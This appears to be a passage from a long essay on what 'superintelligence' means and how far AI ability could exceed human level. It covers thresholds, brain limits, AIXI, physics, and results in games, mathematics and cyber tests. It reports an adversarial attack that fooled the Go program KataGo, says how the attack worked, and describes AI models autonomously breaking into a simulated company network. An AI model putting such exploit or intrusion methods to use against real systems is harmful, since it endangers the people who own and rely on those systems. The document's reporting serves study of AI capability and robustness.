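A more basic doubt is whether "more intelligent" is a single direction. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against linear models of intelligence. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways that don't fit familiar human patterns. Égré makes a related point about the word "intelligent". It leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them, as well as the cut-off, which is all that "tall" leaves open.

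If one AI is better than another at everything, it is further along however anyone weighs the abilities. If it is better at mathematics but worse at negotiation, which one is further along depends on what the AI is for. Such comparisons are therefore more reliable for systems far ahead of people at nearly everything than for the systems of 2026, whose abilities are uneven.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the direction the word points in than on a threshold, which is why the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website can call their rough definitions good enough for the book. Their argument depends partly on the claims that AI will surpass humans at some point and that powerful AIs will probably stubbornly pursue goals of their own. A critic can dispute both claims, but neither depends on whether ChatGPT is "really" at human level. According to Wilks, Bostrom similarly conceded in his 2014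 book that his preliminary definition, which refers to "many very general cognitive domains", was vague.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sets a minimum for superintelligence but leaves room for AIs far above it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he counts an AI as a "full-blown" superintelligence if it is vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible. The weakest system that meets this standard is enough for him, and he calls it a "minimal superintelligence". He distinguishes it from far more powerful "maximally superintelligent" agents, the most powerful that anyone could build once science and technology had gone as far as they can.

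Carlsmith uses the distinction to divide the work between people and AIs. He thinks people should learn to get safe help from minimal systems rather than try to solve in advance every problem that maximal ones would raise. The minimal systems could then work out how to go further, or report that they couldn't find a safe way. The boundary of "minimal" is blurry, but its exact location matters little, since he expects AIs that fall short of it to be strongly superhuman in some important fields and to raise some of the same difficulties there.

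People once used "AGI" in this loose way too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that it no longer points even in a rough direction, because listeners now imagine totally different things. She thinks it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when the original ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but clearly general. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also calls AGI much vaguer and less useful than superintelligence, arguing that an AI could become a national security concern without counting as AGI, because it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car.

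A vague word for a destination is probably most useful when the destination is far away. From Edinburgh, London and Brighton are both "down south", but from Croydon they lie in opposite directions. If so, "superintelligence" will become less useful as AI approaches the less demanding definitions of the word, for the same reason that "AGI" did.

### Which claims need a bar

Supervaluationists hold that a vague statement is true if it is true under every reasonable way of making its words precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections to this as a theory of truth. For instance, it implies that a child stopped being a child on some particular day, even though there is no specific day of which that is true. The idea is still useful for checking an argument about AI. A reader can try the claim with a low, a middling and a high threshold for superintelligence and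 see whether the answer changes.

"A pocket calculator is not superintelligent" is true wherever the bar is set, but "Superintelligence will arrive by 2028" may be true for some bars and false for others. How long people disagree about whether it has arrived depends on how fast AI improves. If the bars are again 1, 3 and 6 units above human level, and AI improves by 3 units a year after reaching human level, it passes them after four months, one year and two years, so the disagreement lasts 20 months. At half a unit a year, it passes them after two, six and twelve years, and the disagreement lasts a decade.

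The lowest and highest bars are 5 units apart, so at a steady speed the disagreement lasts 5 divided by that speed. Someone who expects very fast progress can therefore be careless about definitions, but anyone who expects slow progress, or doesn't know which to expect, needs to be careful.

Progress need not be steady. The table adds a case in which the speed doubles every year and one in which it halves.

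| Units gained each year | Passes 1 unit | Passes 3 units | Passes 6 units | From first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 every year | 4 months | 1 year | 2 years | 20 months |
| ½ every year | 2 years | 6 years | 12 years | 10 years |
| ½, then 1, 2, 4 and so on | 18 months | 33 months | About 44 months | About 2 years |
| 2, then 1, ½, ¼ and so on | 6 months | 2 years | Never | No end |

In the last row, AI approaches 4 units but never passes it. "AI will become superintelligent one day" is then true for people with the two lower bars and false for people with the highest. Leaving out the date makes the claim safe only if the ceiling is above every bar people might reasonably have in mind.

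Real forecasts also change a great deal with the threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which experts' median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey is too old for the dates themselves to be of much use now, but the 69-year gap between them is striking. Wording probably explains some of the gap, since a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. If so, forecasts depend on how the threshold is worded as well as on how high it is.

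The claim that people will be unable to check a superintelligence's work depends on where the threshold for superintelligence is set. Suppose human checking fails at 2 units above human level. A system at 1.5 units is superintelligent by the lowest standard, but people can still check its work. It is safer to claim that checking fails at some point as AI improves, which is true whether that point is 2 units or 5. OpenAI could begin work on new methods in 2023 without knowing where that point was.

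Human checking of AI work will fail at different points in different fields, and in some it may hardly fail at all. A mathematician can trust a proof by a far cleverer AI if a program such as Lean has checked every step, provided she is sure that the theorem is the one she asked for. No program can check a business strategy or a diplomatic plan like that. The claim that checking will fail also doesn't specify how far AI must surpass humans first, so a company can't use it to work out when its new methods have to be ready. To find that out, someone has to keep testing how many of an AI's mistakes human checkers catch as the systems improve.

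### Claims that nobody can prove wrong

An obvious objection is that a vague prediction can't be proved wrong. If OpenAI has an impressive system in 2028, Altman can call it an early version of true superintelligence and a critic can disagree, and nothing Altman said in New Delhi will settle who is right. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes this objection about AGI, arguing that when researchers frame their claims around a vague and contested concept, it becomes harder to work out what they are claiming, which worsens existing problems with bad science in AI.

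Mathematics can hide the same weakness. Wilks calls a formula in Bostrom's 2014 book decorative. The formula, d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, sets the growth rate of intelligence equal to the effort going into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Wilks is right that it can't produce a date, because nobody has units for effort or resistance. But it does indicate a direction, since it implies that progress speeds up only while effort grows faster than resistance.

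The complaint is fair for forecasts that give a date, and stating a threshold with the date fixes the problem, but it is not fair for every vague claim. "AI will go well beyond human level" would be false by anyone's standard if AI stalled at the level of a competent office worker for a century. A vague claim is hard to refute only in borderline cases. How much that matters depends on how wide the borderline region is and how long AI spends in it, which in the example could be 20 months or ten years.

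Worse, a speaker can change the bar halfway through an argument. Suppose someone argues that superintelligence is two years away and that nobody could stop a superintelligence from taking over the world, so in two years nobody will be able to stop AI from taking over. Each premise may sound plausible. But suppose that AI will be 2 units above human level in two years, and that only a system at 6 units or more could take over. Then the first premise is true only if the bar is at 2 or lower, and the second only if it is at 6 or higher, so no single bar makes both true.

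Each premise is true on some reading, but no single threshold makes both true, so the argument fails. It makes the same mistake as arguing that nobody should work because no child should work and everyone is somebody's child. People who argue this way about AI are not necessarily being dishonest. They may picture a very good research assistant when they think about dates and something godlike when they think about danger, and not notice the switch. A reader can catch it by picking one threshold, substituting it for "superintelligence" throughout, and rereading the argument.

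## Why the ceiling is thought to lie far above human level

Anyone who says that AI will go far beyond human level assumes that much greater ability is possible. Nobody has yet met a mind far above people at everything, so the general arguments for this assumption are indirect. They start from the limits of brains, the advantages of computers, the differences between people, and mathematics and physics.

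### Brains on a small budget

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the circuits in a computer chip switch billions of times a second. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, so the brain can't be very large at birth.

These limits come from food, childbirth and the chemistry of nerve cells, none of which constrain a computer. A data centre that draws 200 megawatts uses as much power as ten million brains. Signals in a computer can also travel much faster. A nerve signal moves at roughly 30 metres a second, so it takes about 5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, so a computer stretching from London to Rome could in principle send a signal from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

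Stone Age mothers could only deliver and feed babies with brains up to a certain size, and it would be a strange coincidence if that size also allowed about the highest intelligence possible. Bostrom went further in his 2014 book, claiming that people were probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. Once they were just clever enough to farm and write, they developed computers within about ten thousand years, which gave evolution little time to improve their brains. Evolution also didn't select for scientific ability. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI, points out that people do science with a general reasoning ability that evolved because it helped their ancestors survive.

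One objection is that removing these limits helps only if they were what held brains back. A sperm whale's brain weighs about five times as much as a person's, but whales have not developed science. The human brain also uses its 20 watts very efficiently. Forethought estimates that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person's brain uses by adulthood. An engineer with enough electricity to run ten million brains can therefore waste much of it on inefficient learning.

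This is a good reason not to expect ability to rise in proportion to power or size. It is a much weaker explanation for the coincidence, because a design can be excellent within its limits and still fall far short of what is possible outside them. Birds, for example, fly very efficiently, but no bird can carry 400 people across the Atlantic.

### What computers can do that brains can't

A computer program can also do things that no brain of any size can do. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds. Today's language models can read several books in seconds. With more chips, they can think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. Their working memory can be far larger than a person's, and they can memorise much of the internet. They can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running.

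Copying, which Bostrom had pointed to in 1998, is probably the most important difference. If an AI learned to plan operations through the equivalent of ten years' practice, a hospital could have a thousand copies that afternoon, each with all ten years' experience. If each copy then spent a day on different cases and they pooled the resulting changes to their internal connections, each could end the day with something like a thousand days' experience. Genewein and colleagues caution that sharing recordings of actions, rather than the learned skills, may not be enough for others to learn which actions caused which results.

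All six advantages grow as chips improve. People also gain from faster computers, but much less, so the gap widens. Genewein and colleagues therefore doubt that AI will stop improving at about human level, at least if you count what many AIs can do together. The qualification matters because it is easier to see why a million copies would surpass a person than why one copy would.

Genewein and colleagues also mention some disadvantages. Digital computing may always use more energy than the analogue computing that brains rely on. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, also argues that people benefit from being slow communicators. People can think far more than they can say, so they have to condense their experience into concepts and rules of thumb, and guess what others mean. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to form such concepts. Genewein and colleagues reply that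 AI seems to pick up many human concepts from human writing, though they don't know if that is enough.

### Better equipment or better thought

Critics sometimes object that everything on such a list is equipment. A printing press copies text faster than a scribe but doesn't improve the content. On this view, AI could become a very well-equipped mind of the familiar kind but never a better thinker. Some also argue that an AI could have no thought that humans couldn't understand, since an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner with enough time.

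If they are right, nobody will ever build a quality superintelligence, but speed superintelligence, collective superintelligence, and an AI that outperforms any group of experts would all still be possible. The ceiling on what AI can do would be just as high.

"Enough time" can also mean an impractically long time. A person with pencil, paper and endless patience could work through any computer program by hand. At one operation a second, she would need about 32 million years to do what a computer running at 10¹⁵ operations a second does in one second. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, a magazine essay sceptical about superhuman AI, argues that all general-purpose computers are equivalent if one ignores time and memory, but that nobody can ignore them in practice, so what a mind is made of affects which kinds of thinking it can do well. Kelly concludes that minds made of silicon will not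 be very human. That seems right, and it also suggests that equipment and thought are hard to separate.

Memory is a plainer example. Someone who can keep only a few ideas in mind at once may never notice that page 3 of a contract contradicts page 300. A lawyer with a much larger working memory would notice immediately, and that would be just as useful to her client whether it counts as better thinking or only as more memory.

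The objection is right, though, that speed and numbers don't show that much better mathematicians are possible. A million copies of a mediocre mathematician, running for a thousand years, might produce only an enormous amount of mediocre mathematics.

### How much people differ

Differences between people are better evidence that the ceiling lies far above human level. Forethought notes that researchers have brains of similar size and similar amounts of education, yet the best in some fields produce hundreds of times as much as their colleagues. If small differences between brains have such large effects, ability does not seem to be levelling off at the top of the human range. Mathematicians still differ in ability, unlike competent players of noughts and crosses, who have all reached the game's ceiling.

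A huge gap in productivity can, however, come from fairly ordinary gaps in ability. Suppose research takes eight skills, such as choosing problems, writing clearly and not giving up, and a researcher's output depends on all eight multiplied together. Someone twice as good as a colleague at each will produce 2⁸, or 256, times as much, and someone 50 per cent better at each will produce about 26 times as much. Success also brings money, students and better equipment, which lead to more success.

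François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a similar objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He pointed out that most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing remarkable. In his view, achievement depends on circumstances at least as much as on the brain.

These objections make output weaker evidence about researchers' brains. But if skills do multiply, an AI could produce far more than the best researcher without being dramatically better at any one skill. If it were 50 per cent better at each of the eight skills, it would produce about 26 times as much, as long as nothing else limited it.

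The argument has another limit that is harder to get around. It shows that ability is still rising at the top of the human range, but not how much further it can rise. The ceiling could be just above the most capable humans or far above them.

### The highest possible score

Mathematicians have tried to describe the summit directly. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that doesn't mention people at all. It is the Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues later used to defend loose definitions of superintelligence. The formula is:

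Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- *μ* (mu) is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a job. It responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, which are numbers that show how well it is doing.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
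- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, its best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. The game has a very short description, so it counts for a lot in the agent's total score. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would get a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue would be useless at nearly everything else.

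Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an agent that guessed 58 would not seem very intelligent.

AIXI, an agent Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and simpler ones as more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted what it saw and lowers that of the others. Before each action, it weighs every possible future by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its method of prediction also makes the fewest possible mistakes on average over all computable environments,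 which sets a limit on how much any mind can learn from a given amount of evidence.

So there is an upper limit, and it doesn't depend on human beings. This is weaker support for a high ceiling than it seems, mainly because nobody can build AIXI. Finding the shortest program that describes something would require running every shorter program to check that it doesn't describe the same thing. Some of those programs never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. Even if someone could find *K*, considering every possible future would take far too much computation.

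Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that ordinary programs can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The proof uses a program that looks up AIXI's first moves in a stored table and makes no attempt to earn rewards after that, because later rewards count for very little. But if the agent can observe just two different things at each step, a table covering 300 steps needs about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Filling in the table would also require working out what AIXI would do. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how close a program that fits in a data centre could get to AIXI's score.

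Nobody knows how people would score, either. Legg and Hutter suspected that the human score might not be very high compared with those of some machine learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. A person could score far below AIXI mostly because she does badly in strange environments that nobody will ever meet. On Earth, AIXI would often do worse than less general systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, which nobody would want AIXI to operate because it would start out knowing nothing about roads. Genewein and colleagues say that the fair comparison is with an AIXI that has learned from the same data, and that even then a specialised program may do better on a particular test.

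The scores also have a technical problem, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or strictly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Leike and Hutter described an environment in which one first move leads to full reward forever and another leads to none. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Any agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999, and any agent that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. With some other reference machines, AIXI scores close to the bottom and an agent that does nothing scores close to the top.

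Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had expected switching between simple machines to matter little for very capable agents. That may well be true, but nobody has found a principled way to pick the right machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

Researchers who want to calculate scores have had to change the definition. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that turning it into a practical test was not straightforward, because a computer can only approximate the true score. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, replaces the infinite set of environments with a finite list of weighted tasks. This makes the score possible to calculate, but people have to choose the tasks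 and weights.

Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't enough to show anyone how to build a modern engine. The comparison arguably overstates the theory's usefulness, because engineers can measure how far a real engine is from its theoretical limit, and nobody can do that for a mind. Genewein and colleagues still find the theory encouraging in practice, since training a large model to predict text roughly approximates how AIXI predicts, with less computation. They describe these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

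### What physics allows

Physics also sets limits, some of which can be calculated. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit uses at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer running on 20 watts, as the brain does, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

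This figure can't be compared directly with estimates of the brain's computing power, such as Bostrom's 10¹⁷ operations a second and Moravec's 10¹⁴, because an erasure is a much smaller unit than an operation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts erasures into floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. If each number takes up 8 bits, 16 bits go in and 8 come out, so the computer loses at least 8 bits. The paper rounds this up to 10 erasures per FLOP to allow for the steps in between.

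| What a 20-watt budget buys | Per second | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit at room temperature | 7 × 10²¹ | Bit erasures |
| The same limit, converted | 7 × 10²⁰ | FLOP |
| The brain, Bostrom's estimate | 10¹⁷ | Operations, counted from signals between neurons |
| The brain, from Forethought's figure for lifetime learning | 10¹⁵ | FLOP, if the learning takes 30 years |
| The brain, Moravec's estimate | 10¹⁴ | Operations, scaled up from the retina |
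| Computer chips in 2025 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | FLOP |

If all these operations were equivalent, the limit would be 7,000 times Bostrom's estimate for the brain and 7 million times Moravec's. They are not really equivalent, and nobody knows how many arithmetic operations it takes to do the work of one connection between neurons. The brain estimates also differ by a factor of a thousand, so chips in 2025 were already more energy-efficient than the brain by Moravec's estimate but 500 times less efficient by Bostrom's. Still, if the conversion were off by a factor of a thousand, the limit would remain above the highest of these estimates.

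A computer might get around Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information, and engineers have proposed "reversible" computers that avoid erasing it. Other limits are harder to avoid, such as the speed of light and the amount of information that can fit into a given space with a given amount of energy. None of these limits suggests that the human brain, which runs on 20 watts and fits inside a skull, is anywhere near the most that physics allows. But they are limits on computing, and more computing does not necessarily produce better thinking.

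### How far software could improve

How well a machine thinks also depends on its software. Forethought estimates that better software could make AI training about a trillion times more efficient, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The estimate starts with a person's lifetime learning, which Forethought puts at 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If a FLOP is equally useful in both, people learn 100,000 times more efficiently, a difference of 5 orders of magnitude.

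Forethought thinks the limit lies above the human brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, much of what they study is not very good, and evolution found the brain's learning methods by blind trial and error. To account for these inefficiencies, Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The first step is weak because the 10²⁴ figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a newborn's brain. If some of that evolution counts as training, people learn less efficiently than the figure suggests. A large language model also learns far more facts than any person, so the comparison understates the model's efficiency. The second step is mostly judgement. Forethought presents the whole argument as a rough research note and has limited confidence in it.

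In a comment under *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the creator of a model that relies on a limit like this one concedes that the uncertainty about it is far wider than the range in the model's simulations. Very large conclusions about the future of AI depend partly on this estimate, and the comment adds that a week of research and expert interviews, which nobody had yet done, could improve it substantially.

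*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that algorithms will run into theoretical limits just as hardware does. For some tasks, they already have. Sorting a shuffled list takes a known minimum number of comparisons, and good sorting programs come very close to it. Nobody has found a theoretical limit on learning about the world that is close to what people or AI systems achieve.

A trillionfold gain in efficiency would amount to about two more jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, not a trillionfold gain in intelligence. According to Forethought, GPT-4 took roughly 100,000 to a million times as much effective computing to train as GPT-2, counting both extra hardware and better software. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that meant very little, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about law and science. AI would end up far beyond people if later jumps achieve as much as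 that one did, but it might not if each achieves much less than the one before.

### Problems that stay hard

More computing power helps little with some problems. If a problem with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps to solve, and a computer can just manage 100 parts, then a computer a million times faster can manage only 120, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A computer a trillion times faster can manage 140. Computational complexity theory studies how quickly problems become harder as they grow. Some people have used it to argue that even a superintelligence could do little better than people at many important tasks, because the same growth in difficulty would soon limit it.

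The writer Gwern Branwen replied to this in his essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The theory mostly concerns exact answers to the worst cases, and people rarely need either. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is a standard example of a hard problem, but in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that none was shorter. For delivery companies, a route 2 per cent longer than the shortest is good enough. Branwen also argued that small advantages can add up. An investor who does 1 per cent better than a rival every week is 68 per cent ahead after a year.

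The limits from complexity theory also apply to people. They would imply a ceiling near human level only if people were already about as good at these problems as anything can be, and nothing in the theory suggests they are. Some of the limits are less certain than they look. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some of these problems are.

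Branwen's reply works less well where exact answers matter and every case is hard. Good ciphers are designed to be like this, so a nearly correct key is useless. Forecasting has a similar problem because small measurement errors grow. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, someone who measures the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely can forecast only about 20 days further ahead. An AI could be far better than people at most things and still be unable to predict whether it will rain on a particular day next summer.

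Logic also limits what a superintelligence could do. No program can determine whether every other program will eventually stop, and any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions unanswered. Genewein and colleagues include these limits among the reasons a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They admit that we can't tell from such limits whether it could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

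### One scale or many

Kelly's objection is more basic: intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people. No one can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence either. Kelly therefore calls "smarter than humans" meaningless and expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind, none of them better than people at everything.

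Kelly is right that a single scale would be misleading, but most definitions of superintelligence don't need one, since an AI that is better than humans at everything would rank above them on any scale. He doubts that such an AI is possible, because engineers always face trade-offs and a tool that does everything does nothing very well. That is true when the tool's size or other resources are fixed. A Swiss army knife has poor scissors because it has to fit in a pocket, but a hardware shop can stock both good scissors and good saws. A large AI system could likewise contain many specialized systems and send each task to the right one.

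Kelly also argues that every physical quantity is finite, so each kind of intelligence probably has a limit too. He asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" People are at the maximum in a few simple games, but a finite limit can still be far above human level. Speed is one of Kelly's own examples, and light travels about 25 million times as fast as the best sprinter. His question is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence can grow forever, but it is not evidence that people are near the limit. It would be odd if they had reached the limit of every kind of thinking at once.

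Chollet gives another argument against the idea of general intelligence in his 2017 essay. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that a mind can be good only at particular kinds of problem, and that human minds are good at the problems of being human. But the average includes an enormous number of problems with no pattern. The real world has patterns, and a mind good at finding them can be useful in many fields, from farming to astrophysics.

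He also argued that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not invent calculus. This is a good argument against expecting one isolated machine to become brilliant by thinking about itself, but a weaker one for a low ceiling. AI can use the same books and tools, and a million copies could build up a culture of their own.

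More recently, Chollet has proposed a different limit, calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" in a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. In Chollet's earlier work, the ratio is roughly how much skill a mind gains from a given amount of experience. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, because once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single number like height, but thinks the post is mostly wrong.

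Chollet is right that there is a limit, since no mind can learn more from evidence than the evidence contains. But he doesn't measure how close humans already are to it. Even if they are very close, the limit applies only to how much a mind learns from each hour of experience, not to how many hours it can have. Even the best human mathematician could have spent only five years on a branch of mathematics that people discovered five years ago, but as Forethought points out, an AI could spend the equivalent of a million years studying it.

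## What happened in fields where AI reached or passed the best humans

AI has matched or overtaken the best people in several fields. These cases are more direct evidence about the ceiling on AI progress than the size of brains or the laws of physics, but some are much easier to interpret than others. For example, we know the best possible result at noughts and crosses, but we don't know how good a mathematician could be.

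### Games

AI can only equal people at noughts and crosses. Checkers, or draughts, is much harder, with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but its ceiling is also known. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked out the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, assuming perfect play, then searched forward from the opening until they reached those positions. The work ran on dozens of computers, on and off, for 18 years, and it made their program, Chinook, unbeatable.

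The best human checkers player was also nearly perfect. Marion Tinsley, the strongest player in the world for decades, lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years. Two of those losses were to an earlier version of Chinook in 1992, in a match that Tinsley won. A perfect player could have improved on his record only by avoiding his few losses and perhaps winning some of the games he drew.

AI is far better than people at chess, even though nobody has solved the game, which has roughly 10²⁴ times as many positions as checkers. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated person, is rated about 2,840, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is rated about 3,650. With a gap of around 800 points, Carlsen could expect about one point from a hundred games, for example from two draws and 98 losses. The comparison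 is rough because programs earn their ratings against other programs.

For some years, a person and a chess program together could beat a program alone. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, promoted such teams and was still defending them in 2017. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, says the human partner became useless around 2013.

The best chess programs may be close to the ceiling from the normal starting position. They draw with one another so often that tournament organisers make them start from lopsided openings so that some games have a winner. Most experts think that perfect play leads to a draw, and if so, a perfect player would also draw most of its games against Stockfish. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, so the ceiling there is known exactly, and it is far above any person. In one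 of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate.

After more than two thousand years of human study, the best Go players were still far below the highest possible level of play. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, by four games to one in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes it as making a human lifetime's improvement in days. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil.

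AlphaGo Zero's successors had a weakness, however. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for mistakes in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the new program. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

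KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers, which beat the improved version 91 per cent of the time. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining also failed against most new attacks, as did a different type of neural network. The attackers mainly found new versions of the same strategy.

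No trick can beat a perfect player, so these defeats prove that KataGo was still below the ceiling. They exposed a weakness that its results against professionals had not, and they show that a program can be far better than people at a game and still misjudge something that a club player sees at once.

### Proofs

Although mathematics has no final score, a long-open problem is a fair test of AI against the best human mathematicians, because they have usually tried to solve it and failed.

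In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which had gone unproved since 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a whole family of such functions. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that a separate proof of the generalised version, by people alone, came out on the same day. That proof also covers the original hypothesis, which is a special case of the generalised one. It is hard to say from this example whether AI is now ahead of the best mathematicians or level with them.

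AI also produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in 2026. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed that quantum computers need special structure in a problem to gain a huge advantage. Roughly, if a computer must answer a yes-or-no question by looking up entries in a long list, then on most lists a quantum computer can't do it with exponentially fewer look-ups than an ordinary one. Genewein and colleagues note that the proof is written in Lean, so a computer can check every step.

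Genewein and colleagues mention another result, from OpenAI, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. AI constructed a proof that the solution for a fluid with a force acting on it can "blow up", or stop making sense after a finite time. They also mention a single batch of AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean.

These results rule out a ceiling at the level of the best mathematicians' past work, at least for some problems. But they include only successes, and we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many famous problems AI systems tried and failed to solve, which companies have little reason to publicize.

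The proofs also don't show how much better a mathematician could be, since a correct proof can't become more correct. Even where progress can be measured, the limit is often unknown. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by a method that Volker Strassen found in 1969. In 2025, a Google DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to do it in 48. Nobody has shown whether 48 is the minimum.

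### Breaking into a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI can break into them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the results for AISI's hardest network so far. The two OpenAI models in the title broke in during every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

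Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. Its builders protected it properly and did not plant a way in. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no password for it. The goal was to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models were given only this goal. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

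*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in about five hours. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour, far less than a human security expert charges. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429.

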